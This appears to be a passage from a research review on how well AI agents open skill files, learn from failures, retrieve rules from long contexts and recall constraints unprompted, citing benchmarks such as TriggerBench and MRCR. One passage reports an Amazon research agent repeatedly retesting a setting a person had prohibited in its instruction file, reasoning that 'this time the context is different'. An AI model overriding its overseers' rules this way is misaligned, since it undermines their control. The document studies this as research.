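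### The Skill Roulette protocol

*Skill Roulette* is a protocol for measuring only the first step, whether an agent opens the relevant skill. Lee and colleagues specify 20,400 trials and fix the comparisons before they collect any data. They plan to run Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in each of four coding harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi). In a standard trial, the agent receives one task on a small web server and four skills, one of which matches the task. The researchers record whether the agent opens the matching skill.

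Before the main trials, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code must open each matching skill in all 60 trials. An agent with a true opening rate of 95% would pass this check less than 5% of the time. If the model passes, later misses are therefore unlikely to come from a poor match between task and skill.

The researchers then vary one thing at a time, with ten trials per condition. They test 16 combinations of names and descriptions, from an opaque name with no description to a name and description that together state what the skill does and when to use it. In other conditions, they add near-duplicate skills, give a skill a name and description that point to different tasks, enlarge the folder to as many as 140 skills, reword the request, or combine several tasks in one prompt.

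One set of conditions can inform the choice between always-loaded and on-demand instructions. The researchers put the sentence "Do not use skills or tools for this if you can do it yourself" in a code comment, a project document, the always-loaded instruction file, the user's prompt or the system prompt. If agents open skills less often when the sentence is in the instruction file than when it is in the project document, the same words had more effect when the harness loaded them. They also record whether the agent read the comment or document before opening a skill, which distinguishes an agent that hadn't seen the instruction from one that disregarded it.

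The matching skills contain only generic instructions, so most of the trials measure whether an agent opens a skill, not whether it follows its instructions.

### Writing a lesson after a failure

Agents can write skills and other lessons themselves after a task goes wrong. A useful lesson includes what to do, when to do it and preferably why. Writing one is difficult because an agent often learns only that a run failed, not which of its many actions caused the failure.

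*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrongly inferred lesson. In a simulated household, an agent had to examine an object under a lamp. An earlier system had stored the rule that such a task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The run from which the rule was drawn contradicted it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it could solve without memory.

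Jiang and colleagues found that a skill can help or hurt an agent, depending on whether the runs behind it succeeded. They wrote skills from five earlier attempts at a task and varied how many had succeeded. Across two agents and three benchmarks, skills based on five successes raised completion rates by 11 to 29 points over agents without a skill, while skills based on five failures lowered them by 2 to 11 points. They tested the skills on the same tasks the skills were written from, so a skill based on successes could contain much of the solution. The losses are harder to dismiss because they occurred in all six comparisons.

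The model that writes the skill also needs to be told which runs failed. On one benchmark, when three of the five runs had succeeded, Gemini completed 75% of tasks if the model writing the skill was given the outcomes and 40% if it wasn't.

### Testing a lesson by repeating the situation

A researcher can test a lesson directly by returning the agent to the situation in which it made the mistake and running it several times with the lesson and several times without. Further runs with a correct lesson written by a person would serve as the restored-rule condition and show whether any lesson could have helped.

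Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongPuzzleBench*, used the first part of this design on agents that play puzzle games by clicking on a screen. In one game, the player removes boards by moving their screws into free holes. If the player fills the last hole without releasing a board, the level is lost, but the game doesn't indicate this. The researchers took 24 failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol and restarted each level in three ways: with no memory of the attempt, with its full history, or with the agent's own summary of the failure. The agent reached exactly the same dead end in 79% of the 72 retries, and did so at least as often with the full history as with no memory. It never completed a level.

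The summaries were badly written lessons. All 24 listed the cause of failure as a slip, such as a click that hadn't registered, or a lack of information. None included the actual cause, which was that the free holes had run out. None contained a different plan, and 15 included an instruction to resume the failed one. The agent hadn't simply ignored its memory, since different versions of it led to different first moves in 20 of the 24 cases.

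Even a better summary might not have been enough. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a card with the rules of each game. The share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. The agent could state every rule correctly at the end of 16 sessions, yet it left levels unsolved in 7 of them. An agent can know that a screw needs an empty hole and still not see, three moves ahead, that there won't be one. The retries didn't include a condition where the agent received a correct account of the failure, so we can't tell from them how many dead ends such an account would have prevented.

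*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lessons last when an agent encounters a task repeatedly. The agent, based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, examines a failed attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. It then uses them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when loaded. The researchers compared this agent with a version that simply tried again. Both versions had up to two full attempts each time they encountered a task.

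| Outcome for 185 earlier mistakes | Trying again | With adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first encounter | 42 | 52 |
| Also solved at the second | 22 (52.4%) | 40 (76.9%) |
| Also solved at the third | 18 (42.9%) | 35 (67.3%) |

The percentages are shares of the tasks solved at the first encounter, and the counts are calculated from the rates that Kansal and colleagues report. About two-thirds of the repairs therefore held through three encounters, but the agent with adapters hadn't repaired 133 of the 185 mistakes in the first place. Of the 17 extra mistakes that the adapters fixed at all three encounters, 13 were in GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. On command-line tasks, the adapters fixed only one more mistake than trying again did.

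The agent also loads an adapter only after its first attempt at each task has failed, so the lesson helps it recover from a mistake but doesn't stop it from making the mistake again. That is acceptable for a research question, but it would be too late if the agent had already deleted someone's emails.

During that first attempt, the lesson is absent by design. When an attempt with the adapter fails, researchers can't tell whether the lesson was badly written, not recalled, or overridden, because there is no text to search for and no statement for the agent to repeat. Lessons stored in weights don't take up context, and on GAIA they led to a success rate about 10 points higher than the same reflections in the context, but a text file is easier to inspect and correct.

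*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Amazon that worked on improving book recommendation models by changing them, training them and keeping what worked. Between runs of one system, a person recorded findings and prohibitions in an instruction file, program.md, including that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) causes overfitting and should not be tested again. The agent tested it again at least six times over several runs, on the grounds that "this time the context is different".

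Chandran and colleagues call this memory decay and name the limited context window as one of the causes. The agent's argument that the context had changed suggests another explanation, since the agent appears to have known about the earlier failures. If it also had the prohibition in mind, it either overrode the rule or wrongly decided that the rule didn't cover the new situation. But the study didn't check whether the prohibition was in the context window at each decision, and the agent could have learned of the failures from its research log. The lesson was clear and correct, so bad writing is an unlikely cause.

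The six repeats occurred in a campaign of more than 150 experiments. The researchers say the file made repeats less frequent, but they report no comparable runs without the line, so the size of its effect is unknown. A program could have enforced this particular rule by rejecting any experiment with 100 epochs before it started.

### Lessons applied where they do not fit

An agent can also make the opposite error and recall a lesson too readily. To measure this, a researcher can run a similar test on tasks where the lesson is irrelevant or wrong, and count those the agent fails but would have solved without the lesson.

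In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on 133 tasks that it usually failed without memory and 50 that it usually solved. Before each test, the agent was given earlier tasks from the same software project, and a memory system stored what the agent learned. These earlier tasks were either all related to the new task, a mix of related and unrelated tasks, or a longer stretch of the project's history. The results below are averages over five memory systems.

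| | Related history | Mixed history | Longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually failed tasks: rescued by memory | 11.7% | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| Usually failed tasks: harmed by memory | 7.1% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Usually solved tasks: rescued by memory | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Usually solved tasks: harmed by memory | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

Memory helped overall on tasks the agent usually failed. On tasks it usually solved, memory did slightly more harm than good once the history included unrelated work. Chen and colleagues conclude that unrelated history tends to increase the harm. The results with mixed histories support this, but on the usually failed tasks, longer histories did no more harm than related ones, and the differences are small for a test of this size.

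The researchers then read failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. They found 115 failures in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage of the program, sometimes after finding the correct file. In other runs, the agent adopted a solution whose assumptions didn't hold, made larger changes than the task required, or kept to a remembered approach after tests had contradicted it. The agent had recalled the lesson in all of these cases, so better retrieval or a more prominent reminder could have made the errors more frequent.

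The household-lamp example comes from a study by Lee and colleagues, who collected and sorted 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved three times without memory. A model compared the failed runs with the successful ones.

| Cause of the failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | 20% |
| The lesson was valid but didn't cover this task | 41 | 12% |
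| The agent misused a valid lesson | 45 | 13% |
| The agent followed one lesson and missed a better one | 28 | 8% |
| The model found no link to memory | 171 | 48% |

The first group contains badly written lessons, and the next two contain misapplied ones. The fourth is the closest to a failure of recall, though the agent may have considered the better lesson and rejected it. The largest group shows that the count needs a baseline, because agents vary from run to run. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most of its earlier attempts. With all the lessons in context, it failed 6.5% of them. Blaming memory for every new failure would have overstated the harm and missed that memory made the agent more reliable on these tasks.

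As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose WikiTrace, which combines the two ways of delivering instructions. The harness loads every lesson at the start, and each lesson links to a record of the run behind it. The prompt includes an instruction to open that record if the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. With the links, failures on previously solved tasks fell from 6.5% to 4.5%, and cases caused by wrong or out-of-scope lessons fell from 26 to 13. In the simulated text worlds, the agent opened a record in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

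## Finding a statement in a long context when asked for it

A rule that is in the agent's context, whether it survived compaction or came from a file the agent opened, may still be a single sentence among hundreds of thousands of tokens. The needle-in-a-haystack test is the usual way to measure whether a model can find such a sentence. Some current models score close to 100% on its harder versions, which is good evidence that they can repeat a rule when asked but weak evidence that they will act on it.

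### How the test works

*Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023) provides code that inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long text on other subjects (the haystack), gives a model the whole text, and asks a question that the needle answers. The code repeats this at different context lengths and with the needle at different depths, from 0% (the start of the text) to 100% (the end). Another model can grade the answers.

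With 8 lengths and 11 depths, the results form a grid of 88 cells, which is more informative than an average. A model that fails at every depth, but only at the longest length, still averages 87.5%.

Kamradt first ran the test in November 2023, on a version of GPT-4 with a 128,000-token window and on Claude 2.1. The wording of the prompt affected the scores, and Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test* warns that even small differences can change results greatly. Arize's team ran Claude 2.1 with both Kamradt's prompt and Anthropic's revision of it. Kamradt also added an option to plant several needles at even intervals. In one example, three sentences each name one of "the three most delicious pizza toppings", and the model has to find all three.

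*Lost in the Middle* (2024) found that models used information less reliably when it was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or end. RULER, a set of tests that Nvidia researchers published in 2024, includes tasks with multiple needles (statements placed in the text for the model to find) and tasks that involve tracing or counting items across the text.

Position mattered less in later work on the basic needle test. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models at 8 lengths and 11 positions and found no notable effect of position. It did find an effect when models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, such as "apples" among hundreds of "apple". Models were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came early. The lack of an effect on the needle test therefore doesn't rule one out on other tasks.

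### How a model finds the needle

Most language models use attention heads, components that compare the current position with every earlier token and give each token a weight. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that copy from the needle. They counted a head as a retrieval head at a given step if the token it weighted most was in the needle and matched the token the model produced next.

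In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 1,024 heads, about 13 heads met this definition at an average step, and 238 met it at some point. The researchers disabled the retrieval heads active at each step. As the number of disabled heads rose to 20, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced accuracy much less.

So the model answers a needle question largely by copying words from the needle into its reply, but following a rule may not involve any copying. An agent obeying "don't act until I tell you to" could correctly respond with a list of suggestions that shares no words with the instruction. The experiment doesn't show whether the same heads matter in that case.

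Models with other designs can lack this ability and still do well on benchmarks. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Some were linear models, which keep a compact running memory of earlier text instead of attending to each token. These matched or beat Transformers, the standard attention-based design, in average score across 13 common benchmarks, but they couldn't reliably report a birth year stated somewhere in 500 tokens of text, about a page.

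Allen-Zhu also tried questions that require two facts. One statement gives a person's birth year, another says that someone else was born in the same year, and the model has to give the second person's birth year. No model reliably beat random guessing. These were small models without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so current agents should do much better. Still, applying a rule often requires two facts. An agent may read "get sign-off before you email a restricted client" in one place and find the list of restricted clients in another. A test with one needle and one question doesn't check whether an agent can combine the two.

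### What the harder versions change

**Several similar needles.** In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the haystack is a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests. The model has to reproduce one particular reply. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs", which requires the model to find the poems about tapirs and keep track of their order. Among five models LLM Stats lists for the two-needle version at one million tokens, the best scored 58.6%. Newer models do far better, even with eight needles.

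MRCR resembles the problem of a rule that the user has revised several times, except that the MRCR question specifies which version to return. An agent with three versions of a refund policy has to work out that the third one applies.

In the basic test, the question usually repeats words from the needle, but in NoLiMa it doesn't. One NoLiMa needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma reports that models do significantly worse on NoLiMa as the context grows. It also notes that 72.4% of the needle-question pairs need outside knowledge of this kind, so a model may answer wrongly because it lacks that knowledge, even if it found the sentence.

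Chroma's own experiment avoided most of this problem. For each question, the researchers wrote eight needles that all answered it but resembled it to different degrees. They measured the resemblance with embedding similarity, the kind of score that memory systems use. In short contexts, the better models found even the least similar needles. As the researchers added filler, accuracy fell faster for the less similar needles. The needle and the question stayed the same, so the extra length must have caused the decline.

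**Distractors.** Chroma also planted distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. The question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the needle recommended writing every week. One distractor gave a college professor's advice, another the classmate's worst advice, and a third a high school classmate's advice. In the fourth, the user no longer believed the advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further. The Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

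An agent's context contains many distractors that it could mistake for the applicable rule, such as a policy for another client or an instruction the user has since withdrawn. An agent that can't tell which rule applies may stop and ask, which delays the task, while one that confidently picks the wrong rule may take a forbidden action.

In Chroma's tests, all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences at random than when they left the essays intact. In essays by the investor Paul Graham, which are often about writing, needles about information retrieval were easier to find than needles about writing. In scientific papers, though, the two kinds of needle were about equally easy to find. Two sets of texts are too few to establish that a needle is generally harder to find when it resembles the surrounding text.

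*Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a relevant passage in a long context is harder for models to find when it is shorter. This may matter for rules, because many are only a sentence long.

Chroma also ran 306 questions from LongMemEval, a memory benchmark, in two versions. The full version contained about 113,000 tokens of chat history, and the short version contained only the roughly 300 tokens needed for the answer. Every model did better with the short version, including models that reasoned before they answered. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the chat history didn't give the dates of two events. An agent asked about a rule could make the same mistake, so a reply that no such rule exists doesn't prove that the rule was missing from the context.

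Chroma doesn't explain why length has this effect. The Decoder cites Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind, who said a model has to divide its attention over the entire input. The models in Chroma's study date from 2025 or earlier, and the effects are probably smaller in current ones.

### Scores of recent frontier models

The best recent result is from OpenAI's release page *GPT-6 Astra*. On the eight-needle version of MRCR, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% in contexts of 512,000 to one million. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by almost 18 points between the same two ranges. Willison took the new scores as a sign that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem with long contexts.

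Anthropic's releases have used different tests. According to Agentpedia, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports results on GraphWalks, a test whose context is a long list of the links in a network. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, the model starts at one point and works outward through the links. In the Parents task, it lists the points that link directly to a given point. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

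| Model | Test | Context length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 256K–512K | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 512K–1M | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 256K–512K | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 512K–1M | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 1M | 76% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, BFS | 256K | 91.1 F1 |
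| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, BFS | 1M | 79.4 F1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, Parents | 1M | 97.5 F1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | ProgramBench | up to 1M | 87.6% |

OpenAI ran its own tests and reported each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so an agent running at lower effort may do worse, while jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5* gives the setting for Mythos 5 as maximum effort, averaged over five trials. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models, so it can't be used to compare companies.

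A score is also hard to interpret without its context length. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports the 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at one million tokens. LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)* lists the same model at 93% but doesn't give a length. The higher figure probably comes from a shorter context.

GraphWalks scores are harder to interpret because a longer context also contains a larger network, so the task itself gets more difficult as the input grows, as Chroma points out. The 12-point drop for Mythos 5 could come from the extra searching, the extra text or both. The same model scored 97.5 at one million tokens on the Parents task, which requires much less searching, so it can find information at that length.

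The long-context section of the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has no retrieval test. It reports only ProgramBench, in which the agent rebuilds a program and is scored by the share of hidden software tests the program passes. Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding. The score doesn't measure whether the agent could still state the instructions in the first message it received. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has no long-context retrieval test either.

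### What a high score establishes about a rule

A model that scores 96% with eight similar needles in up to a million tokens can very probably repeat a plainly worded rule from a context of the same length. If it still breaks the rule, the cause is unlikely to be that it can't find the sentence when asked. If the model scored low, that could be the cause, and a developer would have good reason to shorten the context or move the rule.

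For most rules, the needle score overestimates how often the model could repeat the rule if asked. Test needles often have nothing to do with the text around them, which makes them easier to find. In an inbox, the model has to distinguish the user's instruction from hundreds of other sentences about deleting, replying and waiting for confirmation. The score can also be too low, since a rule in the system prompt may be easier to find than a sentence in the middle of an essay.

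The score is even weaker evidence of whether the agent will use the rule. The tester's question names the subject, so the model knows what to look for. In the inbox experiment, the user sent messages more like "Keep going," which didn't refer to the earlier instruction. The model also has no reason to avoid repeating a needle, while an agent following an approval rule has to interrupt a task it could otherwise finish.

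The CONPACT tests suggest that these differences matter, because rules in uncompacted histories of about 100,000 tokens had only 36% of their possible effect. Those histories are short compared with the contexts in the table above, though the table doesn't include the model tested.

Better search tools, like skill files, help only if the agent decides to use them. For example, OpenAI has added an experimental feature to Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra search its earlier context windows after they fill up, so it can recover requirements that its notes left out.

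### Turning a needle test into a rule test

Chroma's question about the college classmate can be adapted to test a rule. Suppose the haystack consists of the user's essays, and the agent can send email. Near the end of the essays, the classmate recommends writing every week, and a professor recommends writing every day.

| | Needle test | Rule test |
|---|---|---|
| Statement to recall | The classmate's tip | "Nothing my college classmate told me should leave this computer." |
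| Where it appears | Inside an essay | In a message from the user |
| Final request | "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" | "Email the editor every tip in my essays about how often to write." |
| Correct response | State the tip | Send the professor's tip and leave out the classmate's |
| Reason to do otherwise | None | The user asked for every tip |
| Scoring | A model grades the answer | A script checks the email for each tip |

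The rule has to come from the user, because developers train agents to distrust commands inside documents, and an agent could reasonably ignore a rule hidden in an essay. To vary the rule's position, the tester can have the agent open some essays before the user states the rule and others afterwards. Both tips should stay near the end at every context length. Otherwise, the agent might leave out the classmate's tip because it never found it, and the script would count that as compliance. An email without the professor's tip shows that the agent didn't do the task properly.

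The final request shares no important words with the rule, so the agent has to recognize that one of the tips came from the classmate and that sending an email takes information off the computer. A short prompt with only the rule, the two tips and the request would test whether the model can make these connections at all.

The tester then runs the same grid of lengths and positions without the rule, and again with the rule repeated just before the request. The original needle test serves as the direct-question probe, in which the tester uses a copy of each session to ask, "What have I told you about sharing things my classmate said?"

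Suppose that at 500,000 tokens, the model states the rule correctly when asked in 98 of 100 copies, which is all a needle test would measure. In the actual task, it leaves out the classmate's tip in 60 of 100 runs, compared with 4 when it never received the rule and 96 when the tester repeated it. Baseline-corrected compliance is then (60 − 4) / (96 − 4), or 61%.

Chroma's distractors can also test for false alarms. If a third tip comes from a high school classmate, the rule doesn't cover it, and the agent should include it in the email. An agent that left out everything any classmate said would get a perfect compliance score but fail to do what the user asked.

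## Recalling a rule without being asked

Usually no one asks an agent about its rules while it works, so it has to notice on its own that something it read earlier applies to what it is about to do. Psychologists call the human version of this ability prospective memory, which means remembering to act on an intention at the right time.

### Prospective memory in people and in models

Einstein and McDaniel (1990), in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, developed a laboratory test that prompted much of the later research. Dismukes (2010), in *Remembrance of Things Future*, describes the usual procedure. Participants do an ongoing task, such as rating how pleasant words are, and must also remember, without being reminded, to press a certain key whenever a particular word, such as "dog", appears. They miss some or many of the target words, but afterwards they have little difficulty saying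 what they were supposed to do and when.

*The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* separates remembering what to do from remembering that something must be done. A direct question about a rule tests only whether the agent remembers what to do. In Einstein and McDaniel's experiments, people's scores on three ordinary memory tests were not reliably related to how well they remembered to act.

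The comparison with language models has limits. A person stops thinking about the intention during other work and has to retrieve it from long-term memory. The rule's text stays available to a model at every step as long as the harness keeps it in the context, so time alone doesn't weaken it. People can also watch for the cue. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments in which this monitoring slows people down on their main task, and others in which the cue brings the intention to mind without monitoring. Tests of models measure only behavior, so they can't show whether models have anything like these two routes.

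### How TriggerBench works

Zhang and colleagues built TriggerBench to compare what a model does unprompted with what it can state when asked. Early in each conversation, the user mentions a constraint, which may be a rule or just a fact with later consequences. After some unrelated turns, a trigger message makes the constraint relevant. In one example, the user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi and later tells the model that they have arrived. The model should remind them to take the cello.

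The tasks fall into five categories:

- risky situations, such as the cello in the trunk
- deadlines, such as an appointment at a set time
- the user's own rules, such as spending no more than $50 on a takeout order
- interrupted tasks that the user should return to
- coding shortcuts, such as a security check that a developer has switched off for testing

The 488 scenarios yield 1,265 tasks. Each scenario has one version with a plain trigger and one in which the user adds another request to the trigger. In 289 scenarios, a third version calls for silence because the user has already dealt with the problem or is following the rule. The 440 scenarios outside the coding category each have a matching direct question, such as where the cello is, added to the end of the same conversation.

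The system prompt contains only a general instruction to bring up problems. GPT-4o judges whether the reply contains the right reminder, and its judgments matched those of one human annotator on 94.2% of a sample of 104 replies.

### Asked and unasked

GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly at every length up to 100,000 tokens. Without being asked, it gave the right reminder more than 90% of the time when the conversation contained only the constraint and the trigger, but less than 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. A version of the open-weight model Qwen3-235B that reasons before it answers fell from 96% to 44%.

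A few pages of unrelated conversation seem to have been enough to cause much of GPT-4o's decline. In TriggerBench's ordinary conversations, which average about 2,500 tokens, it gave 63% of the needed reminders. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the length test's results because it includes coding tasks, which the length test left out.

These results fit the pattern of an unrecalled rule. The model could state the constraint when asked, and it could usually connect it with the trigger when nothing separated them. But the model may instead have recalled the cello in the trunk and decided that a reminder would be unwelcome, since the user hadn't asked for one.

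### When the user asks for a reminder

Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding an explicit request for a reminder to the constraint, such as "please give me a heads-up" if the user seems to have forgotten. The request didn't reveal what the trigger would be. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the needed reminder after a plain trigger. The test didn't include the coding tasks.

| Category | 2,500 tokens, no request | 2,500 tokens, reminder requested | 40,000 tokens, no request | 40,000 tokens, reminder requested |
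|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky situations | 57.4% | 100% | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| Deadlines | 58.7% | 81.1% | 25.9% | 58.0% |
| The user's own rules | 96.2% | 99.2% | 90.2% | 98.5% |
| Interrupted tasks | 96.4% | 98.2% | 73.2% | 89.3% |

Some of the improvement probably comes from making the user's wishes clear, and some from making the constraint more noticeable. The effect of length is easier to interpret because the model had the same request at both lengths. Its reminders about risky situations fell from 100% to 80.6%, and those about deadlines from 81.1% to 58.0%. Doubt about whether the user wanted a reminder can't explain that decline, so failures of recall are the more likely cause.

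Most rules for agents resemble the explicit version. Yue told her agent plainly to wait for her approval, so the results for passing remarks would understate how well agents recall a rule like hers. Those results are more relevant to constraints that a user never states as rules, such as a client's nervousness about dates.

In the risky-situation category, asking for a reminder also made GPT-4.1 speak up more often when it should have stayed silent. It stayed silent in 82.4% of these cases when the user had only mentioned the constraint, and in 73.2% when the user had asked for a reminder.

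### When the trigger comes with another request

The second version of each task keeps the trigger's exact wording but adds a request such as "Oh, by the way, could you recommend a Thai restaurant?" With this addition, the share of needed reminders that GPT-4o gave fell from 63% to 22%, and GPT-4.1's share fell from 73% to 37%. The drop was largest for interrupted tasks, where GPT-4o's share fell by 73 points.

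People make similar errors. Dismukes describes a technician who was about to add sodium chloride to an intravenous bag when a colleague called for help. When he returned, he left out the sodium chloride, which lengthened the patient's hospital stay.

This version is closer to an agent's normal work than the plain trigger. An agent nearly always has a task to get on with when a rule becomes relevant, whereas a user who writes "I've arrived" gives the model little else to respond to. The restaurant question gives the model something else to do but no reason to break the constraint, and the model can answer the question and follow the constraint in the same reply. A model could still have recalled the constraint and chosen to answer only the explicit request, which the replies alone can't rule out.

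### Triggers that repeat the rule's words

The user's own rules were the one category where length had little effect. GPT-4o stayed near 90% on these tasks even at 100,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shared wording. If the user has set a limit on takeout orders and later announces an $80 takeout order, the trigger repeats the subject of the rule, much as a direct question does. In this category, 95% of the triggers shared at least one content word with the constraint, while almost none did for risky situations, deadlines and interrupted tasks.

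Research on people supports the idea that the match between cue and intention matters. McDaniel and colleagues describe an experiment in which the target appeared only once, after more than 500 other items, when participants had largely stopped watching for it. They usually responded if the main task made them attend to the target's relevant feature, and seldom responded if it didn't. For example, when the main task is to judge whether strings of letters are real words, it is easier to remember to respond to the word "rake" than to any word that begins with "r".

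Besides the shared wording, this category also differs in that its constraints are stated as rules, while a cello in a trunk is a fact whose importance the model has to infer. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep the $50 limit and have the user order "the sushi platter for four", with the price shown only on a menu from earlier in the conversation.

Everyday triggers may be easier than most of TriggerBench's, because Groff's dialogues suggest that triggers so unlike the rule are a minority.

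### Reasoning effort and false alarms

A model that always gives a reminder would score perfectly on the tasks that need one. Tasks where the model should not give a reminder reveal this strategy, because any reminder there is a false alarm. In one, the user says the driver has just reminded them about the cello. In another, the takeout order costs $30.

| Model | Needed reminders given | Needed reminders given despite another request | Correct silence |
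|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 69% | 36% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 93% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 97% | 88% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 98% | 92% | 44% |

At high effort, GPT-5.2 gave 98% of the needed reminders after plain triggers, but it also gave reminders in 56% of the cases that called for silence, compared with 17% for GPT-4o. Subtracting this false-alarm rate from the share of needed reminders given is a crude measure of how well a model tells the two situations apart. The result is 42 points for GPT-5.2 and 46 for GPT-4o, so on plain triggers GPT-5.2 may mainly be more inclined to give reminders. The comparison is rough because only three of the five categories have tasks that call for silence. GPT-5.2 was far better than GPT-4o when the trigger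 came with another request.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models may learn to remind in every case. The GPT-5.2 results don't support blaming reasoning itself, because the model seems to over-remind at every level of effort. It gave a false alarm in 57% of cases without reasoning, and high reasoning effort left that rate almost unchanged. High effort did increase needed reminders, by 8 points after plain triggers and by 27 points after triggers with another request.

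Prompts that reduced missed reminders increased unneeded ones, and vice versa. On a sample of 260 tasks, telling GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant" raised the share of needed reminders it gave after plain triggers from 60% to 88%, but the share of cases where it stayed silent when no reminder was needed fell from 88% to 53%. Warning GPT-5.2 against false alarms raised its rate of correct silence from 42% to 55%, but when the trigger came with another request, the share of needed reminders it gave fell from 92% to 57%.

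An unnecessary reminder about a cello wastes a few seconds of the user's time. An agent working through an inbox might make the equivalent mistake, perhaps hundreds of times, by asking for approval the user has already given. A user who gets tired of this may switch the approval rule off.

Reasoning can also push a constraint further back in the context. In a separate experiment, the Qwen reasoning model had to solve a competition math problem between the constraint and the trigger, and its full reasoning stayed in the context. It gave about 76% of the needed reminders after about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but only about 40% after about 50,000 tokens.

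Zhang and colleagues also argue that difficulty has an effect beyond that of length. Among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the model gave the reminder in 47.1% of the 272 runs where it had solved the problem and 37.8% of the 143 where it had failed. They call this gap statistically robust, but even if all the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend from about −1 to 19 points, so chance could explain it.

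### Retrieved memories and notes that stay visible

Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 four memory systems in place of the full conversation. Three searched a store for entries similar to the trigger. The fourth, a simplified version of the Letta system, combined a search with up to 2,000 characters of notes that stayed in the system prompt. After each turn, a model decided whether to add to these notes, replace part of them or leave them unchanged.

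| What the model had | Needed reminders given | Needed reminders given despite another request | Correct silence | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 73% | 37% | 77% | 60.0% |
| Plain search over past turns | 69% | 28% | 63% | 51.6% |
| Mem0 | 71% | 34% | 56% | 53.2% |
| A-Mem | 51% | 23% | 56% | 41.4% |
| Search plus visible notes | 75% | 54% | 55% | 62.3% |

An added request distracted the model and also made the search worse, because the search used the whole final message as its query. For deadlines, the plain search found the constraint in 56.6% of cases with a plain trigger and 15.4% with an added request. The system with visible notes had the constraint available in 95.1% of cases with a plain trigger and 90.2% with an added request, almost always because the constraint was in the notes. In one conversation about organizing photographs, the user mentioned an anniversary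 toast at 4:45 p.m. and later asked what time it was. The three systems that relied on search returned entries about photography, but the toast was in the visible notes.

The notes helped only when the note-taking model had recognized a constraint as important. They contained 93.0% of the deadlines but just 33.3% of the risky situations.

All four systems raised more false alarms than the model with the full conversation. One likely reason is that a search or a note can bring back the constraint without the later message that resolved it.

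### Formatting rules forgotten during another task

The TriggerBench failures could depend on long conversations and indirect triggers. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal tested explicit rules in a single prompt. Each prompt asked for a piece of writing with a formatting requirement, such as using only capital letters. Mittal then added a second task to the prompt: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more math problems, or an article to summarize. Code, not a judge model, checked the formatting.

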